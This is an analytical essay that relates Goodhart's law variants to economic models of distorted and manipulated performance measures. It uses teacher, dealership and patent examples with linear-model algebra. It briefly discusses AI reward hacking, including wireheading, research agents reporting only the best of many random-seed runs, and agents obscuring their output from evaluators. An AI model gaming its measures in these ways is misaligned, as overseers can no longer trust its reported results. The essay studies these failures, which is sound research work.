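# How the four Goodhart variants map onto distortion and manipulation of a performance measure

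## The four Goodhart variants and the simplest way to match them to distortion and manipulation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or machines optimize for the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Writers on schools, hospitals and business have since borrowed the idea, as have researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Alignment researchers have a particular reason to use it, because training an AI system usually means optimizing it hard for a number that stands in for what the designers want.

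A taxonomy common in alignment research divides Goodhart failures into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Economists who study pay and incentives instead distinguish between distortion, where people neglect valuable work that the measure leaves out, and manipulation, where people raise the score without doing the work. It is not obvious how far one scheme translates into the other.

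A school example can illustrate both sets of terms. A school district wants its pupils to learn. Nobody can observe learning directly, so the district sets a test every year and looks at the scores. Learning is the *goal* and the test score is the *measure*, which alignment writers more often call a proxy or a metric. The district is the *principal* because it sets the measure, and the teachers are the *agents* because the district uses the measure to judge their work.

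### The four variants

The taxonomy comes from a December 2017 post by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who counted at least four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) expanded the post and added notation in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. They start from a set of possible states of the world, each with a value on the goal, G, and a value on the measure, M. The "regulator", their word for the principal, cannot see G, so it sets a threshold c and accepts the states in which M is at least c. For the district, a state might be one school in one year, and c the score above which it counts a school as a success. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and measure caused by the optimization itself. They add that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others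 who proposed similar "laws" originally discussed, since none of them stated their ideas formally.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. Suppose the district picks its ten top-scoring schools out of two hundred. Most of them teach well, but several also got lucky, with a question that matched last week's lesson or few absences on test day. The average learning in those ten schools is therefore lower than their scores suggest, though still higher than in ten schools drawn at random. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental of the four and say it is unavoidable for any inexact measure.

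*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the measure to extreme values, where its relationship to the goal differs from that in ordinary cases. For example, on a test written for the middle of the ability range, a higher score might go with more knowledge between 40 and 80 marks out of 100, but mostly with fewer careless slips between 97 and 100. A district that picks pupils from the very top of the list is then picking careful ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

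*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the principal acts to raise the measure and thereby changes the relationship that made it informative. In Manheim and Garrabrant's school example, the teacher is the regulator. (A teacher can be the district's agent and still act as a principal towards the pupils.) Scores on two tests correlate partly because some pupils are better than others at taking tests. If the teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, the scores will probably correlate less, because the training has altered one of the traits behind both. Their paper divides this variant into three subtypes, according to where in the causal chain the principal intervenes.

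*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when an agent whose goals differ from the principal's causes the collapse. For example, a teacher whose bonus depends on the scores changes students' wrong answers to right ones before the papers go off for marking. This variant also has subtypes, which depend largely on whether the principal has used incentives to change what the agent wants.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, restates the list in plainer language and puts it in a rough order. As optimization grows more powerful, Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional effects to appear first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. They warn readers that solving some of the four doesn't mean they have solved Goodhart's law. For a district, that would mean a measure that worked well when teachers saw the scores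 once a year and forgot them offers little assurance about how it will work once salaries depend on it.

### Selection and intervention

The list relies on a distinction between selection and intervention, two things a principal can do with a measure. Selection means picking among existing cases by their score. For example, a district might rank its schools and invite the heads of the top-ranked ones to give talks, which leaves the schools themselves unchanged. Intervention means acting to change a case, as when a district sends tutors into its weakest schools.

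Manheim and Garrabrant assign the regressional and extremal variants to selection. Both can arise while the principal merely reads a list and draws a line across it. The causal variant needs an intervention, and it disappears if the principal goes looking for cases that already have high scores and leaves them alone. It also has a feature that the selection variants lack, in that the principal need not be ignorant of anything. A planner may have an accurate model of the wind across a region, put up a great many windmills in one part of it, and find that the windmills have slowed the wind that the model described. (Mistakes are common all the same: a little later in the paper they trace causal effects to misunderstood or missing knowledge of causes, or to a plain lack of foresight.)

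The same mistake can lead to different variants depending on what the principal does next. Suppose test scores depend on both learning and the number of past papers pupils have worked through, but the school district, which is the principal here, has overlooked the past papers. If the district only selects high-scoring schools, practice acts like extra noise and makes the regressional error worse. If the effect of practice is shaped very differently from ordinary error, say because it does nothing until a pupil has done thirty papers and then adds a great deal, the result of selection is extremal. If the district instead buys past papers for every school, scores rise for reasons that have little to do with learning, and the effect is causal.

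The adversarial variant has no place on this scale because it is defined by who causes the collapse, and Manheim and Garrabrant allow the agent's reaction to follow any of the other three patterns. The taxonomy therefore sorts three variants by mechanism and the fourth by actor. That works for a checklist, but it makes the list hard to translate into a scheme that uses a single criterion.

### Distortion and manipulation

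The economic categories start from the agent. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) modeled an agent with several tasks and described each performance measure by two separate parameters, distortion and risk.

A measure is distorted when the agent's actions affect it in different proportions than they affect the goal. For example, a primary teacher divides the week between arithmetic and science, and an hour of either benefits pupils about equally. The test covers only arithmetic, so an hour of science serves the goal without raising the measure. If the district ties pay to scores, the teacher has a reason to move hours out of science. Economists call this a multitask incentive problem, and it results in the neglect of valuable work that the measure omits or underweights. The pupils do learn more arithmetic, but they learn less science.

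Manipulation is action that raises the measure while adding little or nothing to the goal. The teacher who changes pupils' answers is the obvious case, since the scores rise but no pupil has learned anything.

Later economists still treat distortion and manipulation as separate properties. *Job Design, Learning & Intrinsic Motivation* (Gibbs, 2021) models how learning on the job affects motivation, and finds that faster learning tends to make a measure less distorted and harder to manipulate. But where a job depends heavily on a few key tasks, faster learning may make the employee more able to manipulate the measure. Distortion and manipulation could not move in opposite directions if they were a single property. Authors obscure the difference when they use the word "gaming" for neglect, manipulation or both.

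Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, draw a similar distinction between an AI agent that shifts effort towards the dimensions on which it is evaluated and one that uses resources to make its output harder to evaluate accurately.

### The simplest mapping

The simplest mapping treats the regressional, extremal and causal variants as distortion and the adversarial variant as manipulation. The first three need no opponent. In regressional failures the score contains luck, in extremal failures it stops meaning the same thing near the top, and in causal failures the principal's own action breaks the link between the score and the goal. One can describe all three as faults in the measure, or in the principal's understanding of it, and a faulty measure sounds like a distorted one. Adversarial failures need another agent with its own aims, which sounds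 like manipulation. Demski and Garrabrant come close to saying so when they describe adversarial Goodhart as agents "intelligently manipulating" the proxy.

Akhbari (2026) draws a similar division in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, a July 2026 paper from Amazon AGI on software agents that carry out research. Akhbari credits Manheim and Garrabrant with "separating benign proxy drift from optimization that seeks the gap", where the gap is the difference between the score that a system optimizes and the true quality of its work. This is only weak evidence that the matching is in use, because it is a one-sentence gloss in a survey of related work. Akhbari does not use the economists' terms or say which variants fall on which side, though it is hard to see what "seeks the gap" could refer to other than the adversarial variant. A few sentences later, Akhbari writes that,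 according to the wider literature, the gap is a property of the proxy and does not depend on the optimizer's intent. That is in tension with separating drift from seeking, which seems to be a division by intent.

A wrong match would matter because the economic categories call for different remedies. If teachers are dropping science, the district can add a science paper to the test or attach less money to the scores. If teachers are altering answer sheets, it can hire an invigilator and have outsiders collect the papers. These remedies are not interchangeable, since an invigilator would not bring back the science lessons and a science paper would not stop teachers from altering answers. Someone who diagnoses a failure as extremal, for example, and follows the simplest mapping will choose the remedies for distortion, which is the right choice only if the mapping is correct.

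Whether it is right depends on who acts, what the action changes, and whether the goal suffers.

In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, the variant depends on the role of the person who acts. A teacher changes test scores or grades, which adds nothing to learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it. They classify this as causal Goodhart, but a footnote explains that this assumes the teacher is the regulator, and that the same act falls under a different variant if the teacher is an agent.

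It can be just as hard to tell what the action changes. One exploit that Akhbari lists for automated research agents is to run a method privately many times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) and share only the best result. The agent has selected on noise, which is the regressional pattern, but it did so to get a higher score. It has neither improved the method nor tampered with the scoring.

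Manheim and Garrabrant note that training pupils in test-taking need not make the overall outcome worse than it would have been without any optimization. Altering the answer sheets doesn't change what pupils know. The teacher who drops science breaks no rule, but the pupils learn no science that year.

Even Garrabrant, who began the taxonomy, has been unsure how to classify wireheading, in which an AI system takes control of its reward signal instead of doing the work the signal was meant to encourage. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that it might be extremal Goodhart, because ordinary actions do not touch the signal and only the highest-scoring ones do. It might also be causal, because the intervention breaks an empirical link between the signal and the behaviour the designers want, or it might be a fifth type. The simplest mapping would classify wireheading as distortion if it is extremal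 or causal Goodhart, but an agent that seizes its own reward signal raises the measure and adds nothing to the goal, which is how economists describe manipulation.

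## How economists separate a distorted measure from a manipulated one

An AI system that seizes its own reward signal is hard to classify partly because "distortion" and "manipulation" have so far been described only loosely. Economists have a small model that defines both mathematically and lets them calculate the loss each causes. The model grew out of the question of why so many employees receive a fixed wage even where good measures of their output exist. In theory, employers should tie pay to results, with some allowance for the risk this puts on employees.

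Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, traced the puzzle to the assumption, made in most earlier models, that the agent has a single task. In those models, a bonus could only make the agent work harder and carry more risk. Real jobs usually contain several tasks, so a bonus also affects how the agent divides attention among them.

### When tasks compete for attention

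Holmstrom and Milgrom open with the American dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder and take more interest in their pupils. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and drill the basic skills on the test. They argued that a fixed wage would be better than pay tied to the narrow part of achievement that tests can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out conditions under which the opponents are right.

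Their clearest case is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and will divide them however the homeowner asks. Each activity is equally demanding for the contractor per hour, and a job done with no care is worth nothing.

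Now the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time. An hour spent on care is as much work as an hour spent on speed but earns no bonus, so the contractor puts every hour into speed and the homeowner gets a worthless job. Penalizing timeliness would drive the effort spent on it to zero, which also leaves the homeowner worse off than a fixed wage would. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

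The result is this stark because the assumptions are. The smallest bonus moves all the hours, which few real bonuses do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for tasks that compete only partly, and it is easier to apply to a school. Suppose a teacher teaches some arithmetic, which the district can test, and some science, which it can't. Write B₁ for the value of a little more arithmetic, B₂ for the value of a little more science, and k for the amount of science the teacher drops for each extra unit of arithmetic. If the scores contain no noise, the best bonus rate for arithmetic is

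B₁ − k × B₂

Under this formula, the district should pay the value of the extra arithmetic minus the value of the science it displaces. If teaching one subject makes the other easier, k is negative and the district should pay more than the arithmetic alone is worth. If k × B₂ is larger than B₁, the formula gives a negative rate. Teachers could presumably lower their pupils' scores without any loss to themselves, so the district would do best to pay nothing for scores, even if the test measured arithmetic perfectly.

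A more accurate arithmetic test therefore wouldn't fix this kind of failure. The case for rewarding a task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies reduce that competition. A school could assign basic skills and higher-order thinking to different teachers, so that a bonus for one doesn't draw a teacher's attention away from the other. An employer who can't measure the main job well can restrict what else employees do on company time.

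Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which owned about 30% of their stores at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept what was left, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive tied to profit or sales. The two kinds of store were otherwise very similar. They argue that a franchisee who owns the long-term value of a store has a reason to look after it and can safely have strong short-term incentives as well, whereas a hired manager with the same incentives would let the store run down. This evidence fits the theory but doesn't test it very hard against rival explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves mention another plausible explanation for the homeowner's contract, which is that people keep changing the design of their kitchens and every change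 would nullify the deadline.

None of these agents cheats, and the loss in each case comes from neglect.

### The linear model and the angle

Baker's two parameters, distortion and risk, belong to a simpler version of the model in which all the relationships are straight lines. He built it on a 1994 paper by two accounting scholars, Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie. The agent chooses an amount of effort for each possible action, and the list of these amounts is a = (a₁, a₂, …). Four lines describe everything else:

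- value = f·a
- measure = g·a + noise
- pay = fixed salary + b × measure
- cost of effort = ½(a₁² + a₂² + …)

The list f gives the amount that one unit of each action adds to the goal, and g gives the amount it adds to the measure. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. The incentive strength, b, is what the agent earns for each extra unit of the measure. The squares in the last line make each further unit of an action harder than the one before. The principal can't write a contract on value, perhaps because no court could verify it, so the principal has to pay based on the measure.

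Take the agent first. One more unit of action i earns the agent b × gᵢ, and it costs aᵢ, because the cost ½aᵢ² rises at the rate aᵢ. The agent carries on until the two are equal, so the agent's choice is

a = b × g

The list f does not appear in this result, so the agent's effort on an action depends only on how that action affects the measure, not on how much the principal cares about it.

Next, the principal chooses b. The fixed salary divides the gains between the two parties but doesn't change their total, so the best b is the one that makes the total surplus, value minus the cost of effort, as large as possible. Putting a = b × g into the first and last lines gives

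surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g)

This rises with b at first and then falls, and it peaks at

b* = (f·g) / (g·g)

where the surplus is (f·g)² / 2(g·g). If the principal could pay for value directly, the agent would choose a = f and the surplus would be ½(f·f), the best possible. Dividing the first surplus by the second gives

(f·g)² / ((f·f)(g·g)) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and g, with each list drawn as an arrow. If the arrows point the same way, paying for the measure gives the principal as much surplus as paying for value would. At 45 degrees the principal gets half that surplus, and at 90 degrees the measure is useless. The length of g doesn't matter, because the principal can pay less per point if the measure runs high. Baker proposed the cosine of this angle as an index of how well a measure matches the goal. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde 2007)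 uses the squared cosine, which equals the share of the best possible surplus that the principal gets.

Noise, Baker's second parameter, does not affect the angle. It matters only if the agent dislikes risk, in which case the principal should lower b.

This simplified model treats the cost of each action as separate, so paying for arithmetic doesn't pull the teacher out of science lessons, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model it does. Here the teacher never has a reason to teach science at all. The share of surplus also equals the squared cosine only for this particular cost of effort. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* extends the index to other cost functions and finds that the original version is specific to its context, though redefining the tasks can make it work elsewhere. The angle therefore depends on the available actions and their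 costs as well as on the measure.

### An action that raises the score and nothing else

The same model covers manipulation, which is an action that adds no value (a zero in f) but raises the measure (a positive number in g). Feltham and Xie called it window dressing. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004), in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, point out that manipulation in this sense is "really a special case of distorted incentives". g points in a different direction from f whether the measure gives the wrong weight to work that has value or gives weight to something that has none.

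In the linear model, manipulation is a kind of distortion. This undermines the simplest mapping of the Goodhart variants, which treats each failure as either distortion or manipulation. Neglect and manipulation, however, can be mutually exclusive.

A distorted measure and a manipulated one can look alike, as an example with three actions shows. A primary teacher can teach arithmetic, teach science or alter answer sheets. Each unit of teaching in either subject adds 1 to the goal and altering answers adds nothing, so f = (1, 1, 0). If the district paid for value directly, it would get one unit of each subject. The value would be 2 and the cost of effort 1, leaving a surplus of 1, the highest possible.

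Suppose first that the district uses an arithmetic test and has outsiders supervise it, so tampering is impossible. Then g = (1, 0, 0). Both f·g and g·g are 1, so b* = 1. The teacher teaches one unit of arithmetic and no science, which is a case of pure neglect.

Suppose instead that the test covers both subjects properly, but the teacher keeps the papers overnight and can tamper with them. Let g = (1, 1, √2), where √2 is chosen so that the two cases give equal results. This is equivalent to tampering that earns as many points per unit as teaching but is half as burdensome for the teacher. Then f·g = 2 and g·g = 4, so b* = 0.5. The teacher supplies half a unit of each subject and about 0.71 units of tampering. This is pure manipulation, since the test weights the two subjects exactly as the district would.

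| | Arithmetic test, supervised | Full test, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Measure, g | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, √2) |
| Best incentive strength, b* | 1 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic taught | 1 | 0.5 |
| Science taught | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tampering | 0 | 0.71 |
| Value to the district | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of the teacher's effort | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Surplus | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total bonus paid | 1 | 1 |
| Reading on the measure | 1 | 2 |

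In both cases, the angle is 45 degrees, the total bonus is the same, and the district loses half of the best possible surplus. An economist who knew only the angle could work out the district's loss but couldn't tell whether anybody was cheating.

One can split any measure into a part that points along f and a part at right angles to it. The unsupervised test splits into (1, 1, 0), which is f itself, and (0, 0, √2), which is the tampering. The arithmetic test splits into (½, ½, 0), which is half of f, and (½, −½, 0), which is a swap in which the teacher gives up some science for the same amount of arithmetic. The swap raises the score but leaves the total value unchanged. With this cost of effort, the algebra does not distinguish the swap, which is an ordinary teaching decision, from the tampering, which is fraud.

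This complicates the definition of manipulation, because the swap would meet it if counted as a single action. The definition works only if someone first lists the separate actions, such as an hour of arithmetic, an hour of science or an evening with the answer sheets, and then asks what each adds on its own. By that test, an evening with the answer sheets is manipulation and an hour of arithmetic is not.

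Budde's work has the same difficulty in another form. He studied the balanced scorecard, a management method that combines financial and non-financial measures, and formally defined a set of measures as balanced if the agent cannot change one of them without also changing another measure or the goal. According to Budde, this prevents a manager from gaming the score, by which he means raising pay without affecting the goal. Nobody can tamper with the supervised arithmetic test, but when the district uses it alone, the swap makes it fail his condition. For a single measure, his condition therefore rules out neglect as well as manipulation.

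### The inflated score, the remedy and the resemblance to noise

The measure reads 1 with the arithmetic test and 2 with the unsupervised test, but the value is 1 in both cases, because half of the points on the unsupervised test come from altered papers. If the district hadn't noticed the tampering and had paid the full rate, b = 1, the gap between the reading and the value would have grown from 1 to 2. The teacher would have taught one unit of each subject, as much as the district could want, and the measure would have read 4 against a value of 2. The teacher would also have put as much effort into altering answer sheets as into teaching, which would have used up the entire surplus.

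An inflated reading is evidence of manipulation only if the measure is scaled correctly. On both tests in the example, a unit of real teaching earns one point, which matches its value. If the district marked the supervised arithmetic test out of twice as many points, g would be (2, 0, 0), the best b would fall to 0.5, and the reading would be 2 when the value was only 1, even without tampering. In practice, a district rarely knows how much learning a point represents, so it needs an outside check before it can call a score inflated.

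The model also predicts how much each remedy would help. If the district adds a separate, supervised science test, it can pay 1 for each subject in the neglect case, and the surplus rises from 0.5 to the best possible 1. In the manipulation case, Budde's formula for combining several measures puts a weight of one third on the old test and two thirds on the new one. The surplus then rises only to 0.67, and the teacher still does about two thirds as much tampering as before. If the district instead introduces checks that make tampering four times as hard for the teacher, the surplus rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the manipulation case and stays at 0.5 in the neglect case.

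Noise can imitate manipulation in the same way that manipulation imitates neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark in a footnote that one can choose the cost of manipulation so that the best incentives come out exactly as they would for a noisy measure and an agent who dislikes risk. The example can be made to show this. Take a supervised test of both subjects, g = (1, 1, 0), and add noise. In their model the risk costs the agent ½ × r × b² × σ², where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the noise, and the best incentive strength becomes

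b* = (f·g) / (g·g + rσ²)

If rσ² is 2, then b* is 0.5, the value is 1, and the costs of effort and risk are 0.25 each, so the surplus is again 0.5. An outsider who saw the district paying half the full rate per point couldn't tell whether it was worried about cheating or luck. But the average score would be a clue, because this kind of noise leaves it at 1, equal to the value.

### Evidence from car dealerships

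Even if manipulation is a special case of distortion in theory, employers may have reason to treat the two separately. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2009), in *Performance measure properties and incentive system design*, studied how American car dealerships paid their managers and distinguished four properties of a measure: distortion, manipulation, uncontrollable risk and controllable risk. Uncontrollable risk is noise in the sense used so far. Controllable risk comes from changes in the business that a manager can see and respond to, such as a move by a competitor, and an employer may want strong incentives so that the manager responds.

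According to the earlier version of the study, from 2004, the researchers mailed questionnaires to 1,203 dealerships in March 1999, with separate forms for the owner, the general manager and the heads of the service, new-car and used-car departments. They got back 1,057 forms, or 18%, with at least one from each of 326 dealerships. Most of the managers' bonuses depended on some version of gross or net profit.

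Managers rated five statements from 1 to 5 for each measure behind a bonus. Gibbs and colleagues used two of the ratings as signs of risk: how far the measure reflected factors outside the managers' control, and how far it reflected their overall performance. Two more represented distortion: whether the measure made managers focus on short-term goals, and whether it encouraged them to cooperate with other departments. The last rating was how far the measure motivated managers to manipulate it to meet the target. A common way to manipulate financial measures is to delay a sale or bring it forward so that it counts in a more convenient year.

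The 2009 paper reports that dealerships put the most weight on the measures that were better on these properties. They were also more likely to base a second or third bonus on another measure if it could reduce the distortion or manipulation in the first. In the 2004 version, dealerships paid smaller main bonuses on measures that encouraged short-term thinking and larger ones on measures that encouraged cooperation, but the link between manipulation and the size of the main bonus was not statistically significant.

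The 2004 version also contains the best evidence for keeping the two categories apart. Dealerships seem to have dealt with them differently. When a measure was easy to manipulate, managers were more likely to say that missing the target would hurt their chances of a raise, a promotion, more autonomy or keeping the job. Superiors also gave smaller discretionary bonuses to managers who had earned large formula bonuses on such measures. The researchers generally found no such pattern for short-term focus. They suggest that manipulation may be easier than short-term focus for a superior to spot afterward, or that dealing with it may take more judgment.

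The data for separating distortion from manipulation are thin. Only one question measured manipulation, and the managers who answered it were the ones who would have done the manipulating. They rated their main measure as easier to manipulate than their second and third ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers point out that managers may give a heavily rewarded measure higher ratings on any question about what it "motivates", so some of the ratings may reflect the money at stake as much as the measure itself.

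The question also doesn't separate two senses of manipulation that Gibbs and colleagues distinguish in their theory. The first is window dressing, which the employer can predict when writing the contract. In the second, which they take from Baker's 1992 work, employees use what they learn after signing to choose the moments when raising the score is easiest. An employer can't allow for that as well in advance, so the dealerships' reliance on judgments after the fact would make sense as a response to it.

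### How economists use the words

Economists don't use any of these terms consistently, which matters when translating their findings into Goodhart variants. Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is the standard source on neglect, but its "concrete illustration of the distortions that testing can cause" is a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who had passed answers to questions on the statewide basic-skills tests to her geography students to improve her performance rating. That is manipulation by the definition used here. A few pages later, Holmstrom and Milgrom list the manipulation of accounting figures among the things their model can handle, treating it as an activity that affects the measure but that the principal doesn't want.

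The meaning of "gaming" varies even more. Budde uses it for manipulation. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, define it as an agent's self-interested exploitation of an incentive scheme to the detriment of the designer's objectives. They give three forms: an agent may divert effort from valuable work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure, exploit classification rules to improve apparent performance, or shift the timing of decisions to catch a temporarily high reward. Diverting effort is neglect, and exploiting classification rules is manipulation. Shifting the timing can be either, depending on whether it does any harm beyond putting the wrong date on a sale.

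The model in the same paper is narrower than the definition. Its agent has two tasks, both valuable to the principal, and privately knows which one is easier. Ederer and colleagues ask whether an opaque scoring rule would stop the agent from concentrating on the easier task. No action in the model has a zero in f, so their results about gaming cover the neglect of a valuable task but not the falsification of records.

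Some cases are hard to classify as distortion or manipulation even with the definitions. American law schools have tried to climb the *U.S. News* rankings by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates, which raises the employment figure, and by cutting full-time places, which raises the median admission score. The make-work jobs are close to pure manipulation if the goal is graduates with legal careers. Cutting places is harder to classify because it changes who is in the classroom. This helps if the goal is a class of able students, though perhaps at the expense of applicants the school would otherwise have taught, but it only raises the score if the goal is good teaching. Nobody can fill in the entry in f, which is the action's effect on the goal, until *U.S. News* decides what the ranking is supposed to measure.

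## Regressional Goodhart: measurement error and when an agent can exploit it

Noise plays only a small part in the linear model, but it is all there is to regressional Goodhart in its simplest form. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the variant with one equation:

measure = goal + error

The error is normally distributed and unrelated to the goal. The equation includes no agent or effort. A principal picks the high scores.

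Suppose that learning in the district's schools averages 60 on the scale of the test. Learning and luck both vary between schools, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. One school scores 80, which is 20 points above average. Some of the 20 points reflect learning and some reflect luck. Since the two vary equally, the best guess is half of each, so the school's expected learning is 70. If learning follows a bell curve too, the general formula is

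expected goal = average + s × (score − average)

where s is the variance of the goal divided by the sum of the two variances. If a better test cut the standard deviation of the error to 5 points, the variances would be 100 and 25, s would be 0.8, and a school with a score of 80 would have an expected learning of 76.

If the district uses the original test to pick the top ten of its two hundred schools, those ten will score about 89 on average, but their learning will average about 74. The ten schools with the most learning would average about 80. The district therefore overestimates its chosen schools by 15 points and misses some better ones. It can correct the overestimate by shrinking every score towards the average, but this leaves the order of the schools unchanged, so finding the schools it missed takes a better measure.

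### Noise as risk

Luck on test day makes the ten schools' scores overstate learning by 15 points, even if nobody dropped a subject or altered a paper. This error fits neither of the economists' categories. Distortion and manipulation both concern g, the list of how much each of the agent's actions adds to the measure, and g doesn't include luck because no teacher did anything to produce it.

In economic terms, this kind of noise is risk. When teachers dislike risk, the best incentive strength is b* = (f·g) / (g·g + rσ²), as in the earlier example of a noisy test, so more noise lowers b*. The effort on each action is b times its entry in g, so a lower b reduces every action in the same proportion. Suppose a fair test covers arithmetic and science, with f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 1). Without noise, the teacher supplies one unit of each subject. If rσ² is 6, b* falls to 0.25 and the teacher supplies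 a quarter of a unit of each. Pupils get less teaching, but the balance between the subjects stays the same, whereas a distorted measure would skew that balance at any incentive strength.

Risk isn't an exact match for the regressional variant either, because the two share only the noise in the measure. A district can make the regressional mistake by ranking schools on noisy scores, even if nobody is paid for those scores. It can expose teachers to risk by tying their pay to scores, whether or not it ranks schools.

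*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the regressional variant doesn't feel like something the original law was about, and that any natural definition of Goodhart's law that includes it would be very broad. The economics gives the objection some support, because Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse under pressure, whereas regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error that is in the scores before anyone uses them.

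### Error that is really an omitted part of the goal

Much of what a principal dismisses as noise has a cause, and some of it may be valuable. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an "ignored additional cause", which can take two forms. Something other than the goal can affect the measure, such as practice with past papers, or something other than the measured part can affect the goal, such as science in a district that tests only arithmetic. They treat both as a worse case of regressional Goodhart if the principal only selects and the ignored cause is distributed like ordinary error, but the two have different consequences for the district.

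Suppose learning is the sum of arithmetic and science, which are unrelated across schools. The district has a perfect arithmetic test and picks schools that are 20 points above average on it. Arithmetic doesn't predict science, so these schools will be average in science and their total learning will be 20 points above average. The district gets what it expected from the scores, though it misses some schools with outstanding science. If it instead ignores the effect of past papers on scores, the scores are inflated and the chosen schools turn out worse than they looked.

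A measure can therefore omit half the goal without causing neglect, as long as the principal uses it only to select. The chosen schools teach as much science as the others. Neglect begins when someone raises arithmetic by using hours or money that science needs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, k is the amount of science lost for each extra unit of arithmetic. If k is zero, a district can pay for arithmetic alone and lose no science.

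Selection can still favour schools that have already neglected other subjects. Suppose every school has the same number of teaching hours, and the schools with the best arithmetic results took their extra arithmetic hours from science. The schools that rank highest in arithmetic then rank lowest in science. The district didn't cause this, but its ranking favours the schools that neglected science most.

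An ignored cause of the measure can also stop being noise. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent who, once the principal offers an incentive, finds such a cause and changes it to raise the score. For example, nobody needs to account for past exam papers while every school uses about the same number of them, but a teacher who discovers how much they add to a bonus can start using more.

### When the agent sees the error before acting

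An agent can also exploit noise, rather than just bear it as risk, if they know in advance which direction it will take. George Baker analysed this case in his 1992 paper *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*. Suppose a company wants valuable inventions but can't write their value into a contract, so it pays its researchers by the patent. On average, more research brings more patents and more value. But some projects yield patents easily and are worth little, while some valuable ones are hard to patent. A researcher who learns after signing the contract which projects are easy to patent has a reason to work hardest on those.

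To the company, the link between patents and value looks like random error. The researcher can see the error coming and plan around it.

For example, suppose two states are equally likely. In the first, a unit of effort adds 5 to the goal and 10 to the measure, and in the second it adds 10 to the goal and 5 to the measure. The measure is right on average, since a unit of effort adds an average of 7.5 to each. The cost of effort is half its square, as in the linear model, and the agent is risk-neutral.

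An agent who sees the state first chooses an effort of 10b in the first state and 5b in the second. The agent therefore works twice as hard when the work is worth half as much. The average value is 50b and the average cost is 31.25b², so the surplus is

50b − 31.25b²

This is largest at b* = 0.8, where it equals 20. If the company could pay for value directly, the agent would choose efforts of 5 and 10, and the surplus would be 31.25.

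If the agent can't see the state, the effort is 7.5b in both states, the best b is 1, and the surplus is 28.1. With the same measure and states as before, the company is about 8 units better off because the agent knows less. If the company could pay for value instead of the measure, the agent's knowledge would be worth about 3 units to the company.

We can treat the two states as two separate actions, with f = (5, 10) and g = (10, 5). The squared cosine of the angle between f and g is 0.64, which is the share of the best possible surplus that the company gets (20 out of 31.25). Error that the agent foresees is therefore a form of distortion.

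The agent privately knows when the measure is generous, and works when effort earns more pay rather than when it is most useful. By the definitions used here, the agent's behaviour in the two-state example is neglect, because work in the generous state still adds 5 per unit and the loss comes from too little effort in the other state. If an easy patent were worth nothing, the 5 would become 0, the best b would fall to 0.4, and work in the generous state would be manipulation. Gibbs and colleagues, who studied the car dealerships, count the behaviour as manipulation in either case.

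### Fresh error and fixed error

An agent that doesn't know the error in advance can still find and exploit it by trying different actions, but only if the error stays the same from one attempt to the next.

Luck on test day is fresh error, since each test brings a new draw. A school that gained 10 points from luck this year can expect no gain from luck next year. If the district averages four years of scores, the variance of the error falls to a quarter and s rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Fixed error recurs each time the same case is measured. For example, a marker who always gives extra points for neat handwriting will favour the same pupils every year, so averaging won't remove the error.

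An agent can exploit fresh error if it is allowed to try repeatedly and report only the best result. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so an agent that runs the same method ten times can raise its reported score by that much without improving the method. Akhbari lists this exploit, carried out with random seeds, for automated research agents. The principal can expose it by running the method again, because the gain will usually disappear.

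When the error is fixed, the gain recurs each time the agent repeats what it did, so the agent can learn which action produced it and do it again. That action then has its own entry in g. Repeating it is manipulation if it adds nothing to the goal, like practising neat handwriting in a maths class. If the action is useful work that the measure overrates, the agent neglects other work. Fixed error matters particularly for reward models because they usually give the same output the same score each time.

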